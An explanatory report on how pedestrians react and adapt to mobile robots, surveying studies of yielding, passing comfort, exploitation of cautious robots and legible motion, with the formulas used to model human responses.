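# How people react and adapt to robots, and why learned policies have difficulty capturing it

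## What does it mean for a person to react or adapt to a robot?

Robots increasingly work in places that people also use, such as corridors, pavements, roads and factory floors. People make room for a robot, judge where it is going, and over time change how they behave around it. The field of human-robot interaction studies these responses. Engineers need to understand them because what a robot should do next depends on what the person will do, which in turn depends on what the robot does.

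Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, give the example of a delivery robot that crosses paths with the same office workers every morning. Suppose the corridor is narrow. On Monday, one of the workers sees the robot coming and steps to the wall to let it pass, which takes two or three seconds. On Wednesday, the robot starts drifting to the left well before the post room door. She is on her way to the post room, guesses that the robot is too, and goes for coffee first to avoid queuing behind it. By the following week, she has noticed that the robot brakes for anybody in front of it, so she walks down the middle of the corridor and no longer steps aside.

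Monday's response is to yield. Yielding takes seconds and requires little more than a sense of where the robot is and how fast it is moving. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, filmed the same response outdoors, including two pedestrians who moved into single file to let a delivery robot pass.

Wednesday's change of plan can happen almost as quickly, but it rests on a guess about the robot's goal, because the worker has no access to the program that steers it. *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave* (2024) treats people in this position as acting on their own predictions and suggests they recognise coarse patterns such as passing, merging or yielding. The guess can be hard to make. In a study of a hospital logistics robot at Tampere University, staff were sometimes unsure where the robot was about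 to turn and wanted clearer turning signals.

The new habit of the second week took days to form and depends on memory of earlier meetings. Mun and colleagues expect habits to drift in this direction when a robot is predictably cautious, and compare this to drivers refusing to let a hesitant car merge. But habits may not always change this way. In *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) observed delivery robots in two districts of Seoul after more than a year of operation and found that people still gave way to them.

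Yielding and the change of plan are both examples of *reactivity*, in which the robot's actions affect the person's next movements within seconds. The habit is an example of *adaptation*, a lasting change in how a person acts with a robot. One can tell them apart by repeating an earlier situation. If the robot approaches on the second Friday exactly as it did on the first Monday, a worker who was only reacting would move to the wall again. This worker keeps walking because she has adapted.

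Researchers use these terms inconsistently. van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx (2021), in *Becoming Team Members*, sort mutual change between people and robots by duration: co-adaptation takes seconds to hours and may not persist, co-learning takes hours to weeks and does persist, and co-evolution takes weeks to years. In this report, *co-adaptation* means that the person and the robot adapt at the same time, each responding to the other's changes, over any period. Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2022), in *The Role of Adaptation in Collective Human–AI Teaming*, mostly use *adaptation* for a robot changing its behaviour after learning something about its human teammate, rather than for a person adapting to a robot. Slower change has been studied less. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of work on people and AI systems that adapt to each other, found only eleven works that followed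 an interaction beyond a single episode.

### Notation for the encounter

The notation below follows Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*. Let $s^t$ be the shared state at time step $t$: the positions and speeds of the robot and the person, and anything else in the corridor that matters. The robot takes action $a_R^t$ and the person takes action $a_H^t$. Both actions move the state along:

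$$s^{t+1} = f(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t)$$

A *policy* is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to its next action, or to probabilities over its possible actions. Write $\pi_R$ for the robot policy and $\pi_H$ for the human policy. In general the person can draw on everything that has happened so far, so the human policy takes the whole history $h^t$ as its input:

$$h^t = (s^{0:t},\; a_R^{0:t-1},\; a_H^{0:t-1}), \qquad a_H^t \sim \pi_H(\,\cdot \mid h^t)$$

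The superscript $0{:}t$ means "from the first step up to now". The step count continues from one meeting to the next, so with $N$ meetings of $T$ steps each, the history can span $N \cdot T$ steps, and Monday's braking is still part of it on Friday. Sagheb and colleagues also give the person priorities, such as speed against safety, which the robot cannot observe directly. Nobody can write down the true $\pi_H$ of a real office worker, but the formula is useful because it shows what a simpler description leaves out.

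The simplest description leaves out the robot, so the person's next step depends only on her own past movement, $\pi_H(a_H^t \mid s_H^{0:t})$, where $s_H$ is her part of the state. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, call a model *open-loop* if the person's actions do not depend on the robot's. An example is a recorded walk played back in a simulator. It can look lifelike because a real person produced it, but the figure will keep walking even if the simulated robot drives straight at it. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, objects to treating people as moving obstacles, because people react to what the robot does.

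A better and very common description makes the person's action depend on the present shared state, written $\pi_H(a_H^t \mid s^t)$. Jiang and colleagues set up their human models this way. This is fairly reasonable because, as Zhao and colleagues put it, the robot's actions affect the person's decision only by changing the state of the world. A person modeled this way can step to the wall when the robot comes close. If the state includes the robot's heading, the model can even capture part of the guess about the post room.

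A present-state policy cannot form a habit, though, unless the state also includes something about the past. Suppose that on ten recorded mornings, the worker and the robot meet in exactly the same positions at the same speeds. On the first five she steps aside, and on the last five she walks on. A present-state policy fitted to these recordings will give a probability of one half for stepping aside every morning, which matches her average but not what she did on any single day. Sagheb and colleagues found a practical example in a driving simulator, where people yielded less and less over 36 encounters to an autonomous car that planned with a fixed model of the human driver.

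Feeding a complete history into a model is awkward, because it grows with every step. Sagheb and colleagues therefore compress it into two hidden variables, a fast one, $z$, and a slow one, $\phi$:

$$a_H^t = \pi_H(s^t, z^t), \qquad z^{t+1} = g_s(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, z^t, \phi^t), \qquad \phi^{t+1} = g_l(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, \phi^t)$$

Here $g_s$ and $g_l$ are the rules by which the short-term and long-term variables change. In Mun and colleagues' version, $z$ is the person's current strategy, for instance how much weight she puts on getting ahead and on avoiding a collision. The slow variable $\phi$ is her belief about the robot, on a scale from 0 (it will assert itself) to 1 (it will give way). Each time the robot brakes for the office worker, $\phi$ rises a little. A higher $\phi$ shifts $z$ towards getting ahead, and eventually she walks down the middle.

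The belief affects her actions only through the strategy, so it is hard to infer from her behaviour. If she marches straight on one morning, the robot can't directly tell whether she is late for a meeting or has learned that it always brakes. It can expect her to go back to Monday's behaviour tomorrow only if she was just late.

### What a human model is for

A *human model* is a policy that stands in for the person. Engineers write some human models by hand, as a few rules about speed and distance, and learn others from data. The simplest use is to predict where the person will be in, say, two seconds. A model can do this reasonably well when the robot's path is already fixed, even if it doesn't capture how the person would have reacted to a different one.

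Planning needs more. The robot considers several sequences of actions, asks the model how the person would respond to each, and picks the sequence with the best outcome for its task. With $g$ for the human model, $\mathbf{a}_R$ for a sequence of robot actions and $R_R$ for the robot's total score, Sagheb and colleagues write the choice as

$$\mathbf{a}_R^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{a}_R} R_R\big(s^0, \mathbf{a}_R, g(s^0, \mathbf{a}_R)\big)$$

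A model of how a person reacts to a robot must correctly predict their response to actions the robot has not taken and may never take. An open-loop model predicts the same path for the person whichever action the robot is considering, so the planner cannot use it to predict that slowing down early would let a worker go first.

A human model can also be used to train a robot, by simulating people in a very large number of encounters, and to test the finished robot in place of real people. Using one model for both is risky, since the robot may have learned nothing beyond that model's quirks. For their motorway experiments, Jiang and colleagues fitted the training models to 40 recordings from a German traffic dataset and separate test models to the other 20. A model can work well for one of these uses and badly for another. In the same work, how closely a model resembled recorded people did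 not consistently predict how well a robot trained with it would perform.

The word "partner" causes a lot of confusion because it can mean either the stand-in for a person that an agent trains against or the agent itself, which will later partner with people. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026), which concerns agents that have to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, calls the stand-ins "partner policies". *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) uses both senses in its abstract, where the "training partners" are the stand-ins and the "agent partner" is the system being trained. Below, *human model* always means the stand-in for the person, and *robot policy* always means the rule the robot follows.

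### How robots and human models learn

*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error. A designer writes down a reward, which for the delivery robot might be points for arriving on time and a penalty for coming too close to anyone, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total reward it can expect:

$$J(\pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, R(s^t, a_R^t)\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nobody has to show the robot the right action, but it needs many attempts. Jiang and colleagues explain that researchers turn to simulated people because attempts with real people are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous.

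*Behaviour cloning* instead uses supervised learning, without rewards or trial and error. It fits a policy to recordings of what people did in different situations, so that the policy gives the recorded actions high probability. The result can serve as a robot policy, if the recordings show how the robot should act, or as a human model. In a common recipe that Strouse and colleagues describe, behaviour cloning produces a human model from recordings of people, and reinforcement learning then trains an agent to work well with that model.

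*Self-play* trains an agent with copies of itself instead of human recordings. If $J(\pi, \pi')$ is the expected reward when two policies interact, self-play looks for a $\pi$ that maximizes $J(\pi, \pi)$. Two copies in a corridor may both learn to keep right, which lets them pass each other without trouble. Another training run may settle on keeping left, and a robot from one run will then block a robot from the other when they meet. Sriraman and colleagues call such shared habits conventions, and describe agents that know only one of them as brittle because they expect everybody else to follow it.

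A *best response* is whatever serves an agent best, given what the other agent does. It can describe the robot: Sriraman and colleagues first train a population $\mathcal{P}$ of partners and then look for the policy with the highest average reward across them,

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi' \sim \mathcal{P}}\big[J(\pi, \pi')\big]$$

The robot must first work out who its partner is, so it may do worse with any particular partner than a robot specialized for that partner would.

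Best response can also describe the person. Dragan models a human driver as someone who takes the autonomous car's plan as given and does the best she can for herself. Dragan argues against modeling the two as players in a full game, each reasoning about the other, because the computation is intractable, such a game usually has many solutions with no way to know which one the person has in mind, and people do not make everyday decisions this way. But the simpler model cannot explain why someone would walk towards a robot to make it brake, as the office worker has learned to do, because it assumes that people take the robot's movements as fixed.

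### The central difficulty

People respond differently to different robot behaviour, so what a human model has to reproduce changes as the robot's policy is trained. If the model is built from recordings of people with a timid robot, and training then produces a bolder one, the model may no longer describe how people respond. *i-Sim2Real* (2022), on a robot that plays table tennis with non-professional players, describes this as a chicken and egg problem. The researchers needed a robot that could already play with people to collect useful examples of how people play with it, but they needed a way to simulate people to train that robot.

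## When do people give way to a robot?

When two people's paths cross, both adjust to avoid a collision, though not equally. In *Collision avoidance between two walkers*, both people changed direction, but the one who crossed second contributed more and also changed speed. The crossing order is usually clear early on. *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?* (Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier work in which researchers could predict the order with 95% confidence 2.5 metres before the crossing, before either walker had adjusted. People tend to keep to that order because swapping it takes larger corrections.

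### Who crosses first

To find out whether people do the same with a robot, Vassallo and colleagues needed a running measure of who was on course to cross first, and by how much. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be the person's position relative to the robot, and $\mathbf{v}$ the person's velocity minus the robot's. If neither of them changes speed or direction, the distance between them after $\tau$ seconds is $|\mathbf{r} + \tau\mathbf{v}|$. The smallest value this will reach is the *minimal predicted distance*:

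$$d_{\min} = |\mathbf{r} + \tau^*\mathbf{v}|, \qquad \tau^* = -\frac{\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{|\mathbf{v}|^2}$$

The *signed minimal predicted distance* is positive if the person will reach the crossing point first and negative if the robot will. Suppose both approach a crossing at right angles at 1.4 m/s, and the person is half a metre closer to it. The signed distance is then +0.35 m, which is close enough for a collision. If the person slows down to let the robot go first, the value falls below zero.

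Seven volunteers, six of them men, with an average age of 26, walked across a gymnasium and through a gate between two high walls, which hid the robot until the volunteers reached the gate. The robot was 1.42 m tall and weighed 25 kg. It crossed their path in a straight line at 1.4 m/s and did not react to them. The researchers timed its start so that it would reach the crossing point within 0.6 seconds of the person, and they analysed 243 trials.

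People were set to cross first at the start of 174 trials, and they gave way to the robot in 70 of them (40%, or 29% of all trials). People who were set to cross second never ended up crossing first. Giving way took some effort. The signed distance typically changed by 0.90 m in these trials, compared with 0.46 m when the person started behind and stayed behind.

Whether people kept their lead depended on how large it was. Vassallo and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.8 m, above which people went first and below which they let the robot go first. If the person and the robot move at the same speed and cross at right angles, 0.8 m corresponds to a lead of about 0.8 seconds. The threshold is not sharp. It comes from the median starting value, 0.81 m, of the trials in which people had a lead of less than 1 m and kept it, so in about half of those trials people went first despite starting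 below the threshold. The median also matches the distance two pedestrians left between them in an earlier, similar experiment.

Vassallo and colleagues think that crossing in front of the robot felt more dangerous, and suggest three reasons. Participants didn't know how the robot worked or where it was going. They were used to avoiding other people, and could expect them to cooperate, but had little experience with autonomous machines. The robot also looked heavy and metallic, as if it could hurt their legs. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The instructions may have contributed too, because the researchers had told participants that an obstacle would be moving beyond the gate, and people don't usually expect an obstacle to make room.

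In *How do walkers behave when crossing the way of a mobile robot*, Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues (2018) programmed the same robot to share the work of avoiding a collision. Two metres before the crossing point, it turned to pass behind a person who was ahead or in front of a person who was behind. Ten people took part, and the crossing order stayed the same in 91% of the 279 trials.

| Set to cross first | Crossed first | Robot that never reacted (2017) | Robot that followed human rules (2018) |
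|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 104 (43%) | 144 (52%) |
| Person | Robot | 70 (29%) | 22 (8%) |
| Robot | Robot | 69 (28%) | 110 (39%) |
| Robot | Person | 0 | 3 (1%) |

People now gave up their lead in only 13% of the trials where they had one. They did so when the lead was around 0.39 m, about half the earlier threshold. The robot's body had not changed, so its weight and metal casing can't by themselves explain why people had yielded so often before. But the researchers changed the instructions as well as the robot's behaviour, telling these participants that the robot could adapt its path to theirs. Some of the difference may come from what people expected before they saw the robot move.

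The two experiments had 17 participants in total, 14 of them men, with average ages of 26 and 29. The large number of trials doesn't make up for the small number of people, because trials from the same person resemble each other. The researchers also compared both groups with human pairs from older experiments instead of running their own. Still, a drop from 40% to 13% is large. A human model fitted to the 2017 recordings would greatly overestimate how often people yield to the 2018 robot.

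When a robot comes straight at somebody, the person has to pick a side. Yamauchi, Tamura and colleagues (2025), in *Waist rotation angle as indicator of probable human collision-avoidance direction*, sent a robot towards 16 students in Japan at 0.5 m/s, from straight ahead and from four other angles. Of the 15 students with usable data, nine tended to avoid it on the left and six on the right, with no significant preference overall. The students twisted at the waist before they moved sideways, and came within 0.66 m of the robot on average. Because the researchers had asked them to step left or right, the experiment shows how people make room for an oncoming robot, but not whether they would do so unprompted.

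Yamauchi and colleagues also describe an earlier virtual-reality experiment in which people avoided an oncoming virtual person on the right 75% of the time, but an oncoming cylinder only 55% of the time. People may share a habit for avoiding each other that they don't apply to objects or robots.

### Passing distance and speed

People can let a robot pass and still dislike how it does so. Researchers usually measure this by asking them to rate their comfort. Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances*, had a humanoid robot drive past 32 people at 0.35 m/s, at distances from 50 to 130 cm. On a seven-point scale, comfort rose from 4.12 at 50 cm to 6.65 at 110 cm. From about 90 cm, a further 10 cm of room made no significant difference. This curve fits the ratings well:

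$$C(d) = 1 + a_0\left(1 - e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}\right)$$

$C$ is comfort, $d$ is the passing distance, $a_0$ sets the maximum comfort, and $\sigma$ sets how much distance it takes to get there. A rating of 6 corresponds to about 80 cm between the centres of the person and the robot, again roughly the distance pedestrians keep from each other. Neggers and colleagues admit they chose 6 arbitrarily, and the curve has no natural cut-off.

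The order of the trials also affected the ratings. People gave an average rating of 5.64 when the robot came 10 cm closer each time and 6.19 when it moved 10 cm further away each time, although both orders used the same distances. They may have been comparing each pass with the one before. The study found no firm evidence of adaptation, and the effect may come from asking the same question after every trial.

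In a second experiment, with 21 usable participants, an industrial robot drove at four speeds between 0.35 and 1.7 m/s. People were generally less comfortable at higher speeds, and they liked it less when the robot overtook them (4.55) than when it approached from the front (5.51). Neggers and colleagues suggest this is because people can't see where a robot behind them is going.

Motion trackers measured how far people moved away from the robot. When the robot's track was 60 cm from their own, people moved about 12 cm farther away on average, and at 80 cm they moved about 8 cm farther. The robot never moved over for them. Its speed affected people's comfort but had no significant effect on how far they moved when they met it from the front. The comfort ratings alone would therefore have been a poor guide to their movements.

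Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, tested higher speeds in a corridor 3.2 m wide, with 32 volunteers and 477 usable trials. In some trials an operator steered the robot at a fixed 1.4 or 2.8 m/s, while the participants believed it was driving itself. The smallest gap averaged 0.95 m at the lower speed and 1.02 m at the higher one, not a significant difference. Speed may still matter to pedestrians, since the gap depended on the operator's steering as much as on their own movements, and only 16 people experienced each speed.

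Comfort also depended on more than distance. Participants preferred the operator's slower runs to those of an autonomous controller that kept almost the same distance and drove more slowly near them. They also rated the operator's driving as smoother, which Jafari and colleagues consider a likely reason for this preference.

A cautious robot can also confuse people. Jafari, Tsai and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot*, ran 200 corridor trials with ten young men from an engineering department. Two of their four controllers slowed the robot early and nearly stopped it just before it reached the person. The slowing left more time before a possible collision, but some participants took it for hesitation and felt less comfortable.

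In both sets of corridor trials, participants already trusted mobile robots, with average scores of 3.84 and 4.0 out of 5. People with less trust might keep farther away, so engineers should not use these distances as a standard for the general public. The 32 participants in the first experiment by Neggers and colleagues were more varied, aged 19 to 81, but they came from a university database of mainly students.

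### Robots among passers-by

People in a laboratory know that their reactions to a robot are being observed. *PeRoI* (Agrawal, Ostermann-Myrau and colleagues, 2025) instead recorded passers-by from above at two outdoor sites, a path between office buildings and an open university plaza. It compared conditions with no robot, a stationary robot and a moving robot. The stationary robot was a Toyota HSR (a wheeled robot with an arm), a four-legged Unitree Go1 or a Neobotix MPO700 (a low industrial base). In the moving condition, an operator steered the Go1 along a fixed route.

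The researchers then labelled each path near a robot by hand as *avoidance* if the person deviated to keep away from the robot, *attraction* if the person approached or turned towards it, or *neutrality* if the person's path and speed hardly changed.

| Robot | Trajectories | Avoided | Approached | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota HSR, stationary | 1,090 | 27.2% | 4.4% | 3.05 m |
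| Neobotix MPO700, stationary | 837 | 34.0% | 1.6% | 3.26 m |
| Unitree Go1, stationary | 1,021 | 26.4% | 7.8% | 3.24 m |
| Unitree Go1, moving | 260 | 26.1% | 8.0% | 3.41 m |

About two thirds of the people therefore walked past as if the robot made no difference. This is consistent with the gymnasium experiments, because the researchers there timed the robot to arrive at almost the same moment as the person, while most people on a plaza 50 metres wide have no reason to change course. Avoidance in PeRoI also isn't quite the same as giving way, since someone who makes a wide detour around a parked robot has not let it go first.

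Agrawal and colleagues found that people kept an average of 17 cm further from the Go1 when it was moving, and they conclude that a moving robot repels people more strongly than a stationary one. But the share of people who avoided the robot hardly changed. Only 260 of the 18,669 trajectories involve a moving robot, so sampling error alone could shift that share by about five percentage points either way. Still, 260 is far more than the 28 trajectories in JRDB, an older dataset, in which a robot influenced the person.

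The share of people who approached the robot may be too low. When cleaning the data, the researchers removed people who lingered or walked in circles, and people fascinated by a robot dog might well do both. Most of the passers-by were students and university staff, so the dataset is biased towards young people, as the laboratory studies are. Because the operator kept to a fixed route, the dataset contains no examples of people responding to a robot that responds to them.

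None of these studies lasted long enough for people to get used to the robots. Cheon and Shin chose their districts of Seoul because delivery robots were already familiar there, and walked alongside them for a week in each. People had little choice but to give way, because the robots rarely moved aside and, when somebody blocked them, sounded a horn or played a recorded request to pass. Unfamiliarity could explain why people yielded in the gymnasium, but it is a weaker explanation in a neighbourhood where robots had been making deliveries for over a year.

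Yielding did not always go smoothly. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), also based on fieldwork with delivery robots, describes abrupt stops and near-collisions in a business district, where people hurried along looking at their phones and the robots were only knee-high. In the quieter of Cheon and Shin's districts, people often stopped to watch. Responses also varied within a day. Office workers on their way to lunch complained that a robot was blocking the pavement, while others coming back from lunch patted it. Cheon and Shin give no counts, so one can't compare how often people yielded in Seoul with the percentages in PeRoI.

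### Taking advantage of a cautious robot

A robot that always stops for people gives them a reason not to yield. If enough of them walk in front of it, it may hardly move, which roboticists call the *freezing robot problem*. At a trade fair described in *Empowering Autonomous Shuttles with Next-Generation Infrastructure* (2024), pedestrians walked against a red light 65 times in 208 crossings in front of an automated shuttle. Most of them were knowingly testing it, and some held it up for more than 40 seconds. The rate on an ordinary street could be lower, because commuters are probably less curious than visitors to a trade fair, or higher, once commuters have learned that the shuttle always stops.

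Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a possible remedy, a vehicle that usually yields but sometimes doesn't. It follows a model called Sequential Chicken, in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the point where their paths cross, along tracks divided into boxes. At every turn, each of them moves either one box (slow) or two (fast), without knowing what the other will choose. Going slow costs time. If both arrive together, each pays a penalty $U_{crash}$, expressed as the number of seconds of delay that would be equally bad. With $y$ and $x$ boxes left for the vehicle and the pedestrian, the value of a position depends on the four positions that can follow:

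$$v_{y,x} = \text{value}\begin{bmatrix} v_{y-1,x-1} & v_{y-1,x-2} \\ v_{y-2,x-1} & v_{y-2,x-2} \end{bmatrix}$$

"Value" here means what both sides can expect at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. This game allows only two speeds and no swerving, so Dragan's objection that such games are intractable does not apply. In the solution, both sides become more likely to yield as they get closer, but the probability never reaches one. The small chance that the vehicle will keep going gives pedestrians a reason to let it pass.

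In the experiment, 27 people each crossed 20 times in front of a real vehicle with a safety operator on board. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts, but this is weak evidence of what would happen on a street. The experimenter started the vehicle closer to the crossing point after each crossing the pedestrian won and further away after each one they lost, which pushes the result towards an even split. The conditions were also artificial. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 m/s, and pedestrians had to step on every floor tile so that they walked slowly enough to match it.

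The model fitted the pedestrians' choices best with a collision penalty of only 3 seconds, although Soni and Fox would expect something like millions of seconds for a real collision. The low speed and the safety operator probably made a collision seem harmless, and the penalty may partly reflect the discomfort of getting too close. The operator had to make three emergency stops. The participants involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without one.

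Soni and Fox write that pedestrians quickly learn to push in front of a robot that always stops, citing an earlier video analysis. Their own experiment did not test this because their vehicle did not always stop. Sagheb and colleagues provide more direct evidence of learning. People in their driving simulator yielded less and less, although they were drivers, not pedestrians.

Some people may already be less inclined to give way to driverless cars than to human drivers. In an online survey by Zhao and others (2022), summarised in *Wait or cross?* (2026), 493 people in Australia reported a stronger intention to cross in risky situations in front of driverless cars than in front of human drivers, and saw less risk in doing so. However, people may not act as they say they would in a questionnaire, and observations of real traffic also show them being careful. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025)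 identifies 23 cases in which pedestrians hesitated in front of a vehicle turning left. Nine involved driverless cars, even though the dataset contained relatively few of them. Several of the pedestrians facing driverless cars slowed down as the car entered the junction and kept slowing, although it did nothing sudden. Human drivers often braked earlier, near the stop line, which may have made it clearer to pedestrians that they could go.

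## How do people infer a robot's goal and change their own plans?

The pedestrians who hesitated in front of a turning driverless car had to work out from its movement whether it would let them cross. People make similar guesses about each other. If someone in a kitchen walks straight towards the kettle, an onlooker assumes she wants the kettle, because there would have been a shorter way to the fridge. The onlooker is relying on what psychologists call the *principle of rational action*, the assumption that others pursue their goals efficiently. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, cite evidence that people apply this principle to robots too, and turn it into a formula for predicting what goal an observer will think a robot has.

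### Working backwards from movement

Suppose a robot has moved from its start $S$ to a point $Q$ along the path $\xi_{S\to Q}$, and an observer is considering a few possible goals. Let $C$ be the cost that the observer expects the robot to keep low, such as the length of its path, and let $V_G(x)$ be the lowest cost of any path from $x$ to goal $G$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal $G$ given the observed path is proportional to how likely the goal seemed beforehand, $P(G)$, times how likely the path would be if the robot were heading there.

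Dragan and Srinivasa take this second quantity to be the share of all routes from $S$ to $G$ that begin with the observed path. Wasteful routes are possible but unlikely, so each route counts in proportion to $e^{-C}$. Nobody can add up every route, so they approximate each sum by its cheapest route, which gives

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) \;\propto\; P(G)\,\exp\Big(-\big[\,C(\xi_{S\to Q}) + V_G(Q) - V_G(S)\,\big]\Big)$$

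The square brackets contain the extra cost of the robot's path if its goal is $G$. This is the cost so far, plus the lowest possible cost of the remaining path to $G$, minus the cost of the best route from the start to $G$. The probability of a goal falls exponentially as this extra cost grows.

A robot hand could be reaching for either of two cups, A and B, each 7.5 units from where it starts. Both are equally likely beforehand, and each unit of distance beyond the direct path to a cup makes that cup less likely by a factor of $e$. If the hand has moved 4 units straight towards A, it has 3.5 units left to A and 5.5 to B. The extra distance is 0 for A and 4 + 5.5 − 7.5 = 2 for B, so A is $e^2$, or about 7, times as likely as B. If the hand instead veered away from B a little over those 4 units, it might have 4.0 units left to A and 6.9 to B. The extra distance would then be 0.5 for A and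 3.4 for B, which raises the odds for A to about 18 to 1.

| First 4 units of movement | Left to A | Left to B | Extra cost for A | Extra cost for B | Odds for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards A | 3.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 7 to 1 |
| Veering away from B | 4.0 | 6.9 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 18 to 1 |
| At right angles to the line to A, away from B | 8.5 | 10.7 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 9 to 1 |

The straight path is *predictable* motion, which matches what an observer would expect if she already knew the goal. The veering path is more *legible*, meaning that an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. A planner produces predictable motion by minimizing $C$. For legible motion, it maximizes the probability of the true goal $G^*$ along the whole path, with a weight $f(t)$ that makes the early part count for more:

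$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}$$

The two kinds of motion can be the same. If three cups are in a row, the most legible way to reach for the middle one is straight towards it, because any detour would suggest one of the other cups.

In the last row of the table, the hand sets off at right angles to A, which is odd behavior, yet the formula gives A better odds than it does for the straight path. The formula only compares the goals on the list, so it can't represent an observer who begins to doubt all of them. Dragan and Srinivasa tested this with videos of a dot moving along one of seven paths, from straight to wildly exaggerated. Across 297 responses, more exaggeration helped people identify the goal up to a point, but not beyond it. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. They were less confident about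 the most extreme path than about a moderately exaggerated one, and more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how inefficient a legible path may become.

It is also hard to know which cost function an observer expects a robot to minimize. In another of their online experiments, people expected a dot or a human hand to move in a straight line, but disagreed about how a two-armed robot called HERB would move. The researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach for an object and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over a second object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time.

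In *Be a Robot! Robot Navigation Patterns in a Path Crossing Scenario*, Lichtenthäler, Peters and colleagues (2013) studied what people expect of a robot by having 46 participants steer one through a mock grocery store while an experimenter playing a customer crossed its path. In 76.7% of 1,218 crossings, participants drove straight ahead and stopped when the customer came close. They steered around the customer in only 3.7%. This suggests that people expect a wheeled robot to stop rather than swerve. However, the controls may have encouraged stopping, because participants steered with a keyboard, could not change the robot's speed, and only had to release a key to stop.

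### When people have to act on their guess

Guessing a robot's goal from a video is easier than acting on the guess while working with the robot. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), 18 people prepared tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant had to collect the ingredients that went with that colour. Participants worked with legible, predictable and *functional* motion. Functional motion reaches the goal without hitting anything but may take an indirect path. All the movements took the same amount of time. The main comparison used the third of four orders, when the possible cups stood close together and the robot's goal was hard to tell.

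Participants identified the cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. They took much longer with functional motion than with either, but the researchers had deliberately picked the least legible of several functional paths, so this result may not be typical of functional motion. When the cups were far apart, legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion.

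Knowing the goal sooner did not clearly help people finish sooner. Fifteen of the 18 participants completed the order faster with legible than with predictable motion, but the average difference was not significant. Videos showed that some participants guessed correctly, started collecting the ingredients, and then looked back at the robot to check. A study of 18 people could also easily miss a small difference in time.

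One participant noticed that the robot always took the cups in the same order, so he identified the cup almost at once, even though the robot was using functional motion. In the formula, this corresponds to a strong prior $P(G)$, and he hardly needed to watch the path.

When a person meets a robot in a corridor, they often need to know which side it will pass on, not its destination. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) compared five controllers by having 45 people walk back and forth along a corridor 2 m wide while a robot drove towards them at 0.33 m/s. One controller made the robot's destination clear, which in a corridor amounts to driving straight ahead. Another signalled a passing side that the researchers had picked at random, and two more used observations of the person to choose the side.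 The fifth gave no signal.

To see when each encounter was settled, Goyal and colleagues used the minimal predicted distance from the gymnasium experiments. They measured how long before the closest approach this distance rose above 0.8 m and stayed there.

| What the robot signalled | Time before closest approach | Robot's share of the avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | 0.1 s | 9% |
| Nothing | 0.3 s | 14% |
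| Passing side, picked at random | 1.2 s | 18% |
| Passing side, adapted to the person (two versions) | 1.2 s and 1.6 s | 19% and 23% |

Part of this improvement came from the robot, since a robot that signals a side also moves out of the way. But people still did more than three quarters of the avoiding in every condition, so they must have adjusted their paths earlier too. The random signals are further evidence that people changed their plans. The person and robot passed on the conventional side in 76% of encounters when the robot gave no signal, but in only 51% when its signals were random, so people often gave up their usual side to fit in with the robot. Goyal and colleagues can't fully separate communication from obstruction, though, because a robot that moves to one side also blocks it. They also chose these measures after collecting the data.

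Participants reported no difference in how quickly they could tell where the robot was going. Its destination may have been obvious in a corridor, or the signals may have worked without people noticing them. A second experiment makes the latter more plausible. Another 45 people walked the corridor while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. Goyal and colleagues model such distraction by dividing the costs in the exponent by a number $\lambda$. In the example with the cups, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 2 would cut odds of 18 to 1 to about 4 to 1. The two adaptive controllers still settled encounters 1.8 and 2.4 seconds before the closest approach, compared with 0.8 seconds for the robot without signals. The distracted participants rated all three about the same.

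### What happens when the guess is wrong

In the tea experiment, the functional path sometimes seemed to lead to the wrong cup until just before the end. Some people leaned back and waited, and some then hurried to catch up. One called out "Wait for me!" Several saw a purpose in the robot's detours, saying that it was searching or had tricked them, but the detours came from an algorithm that builds a path out of random samples. A robot can mislead people without any mechanism for deception, because they look for a goal that explains its movements.

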